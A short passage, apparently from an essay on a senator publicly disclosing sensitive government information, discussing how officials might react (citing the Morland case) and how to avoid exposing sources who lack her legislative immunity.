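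She should also expect officials to react. If she described a method and they went to court or demanded that the Senate strike her words, they would confirm that she was right, as the government did with Morland's design. If she revealed only that a safeguard had failed, officials would disclose little more even if they responded angrily.

Finally, she should check whether any detail could have come from only a few people, because an official who gave her the information without permission would not share her immunity.
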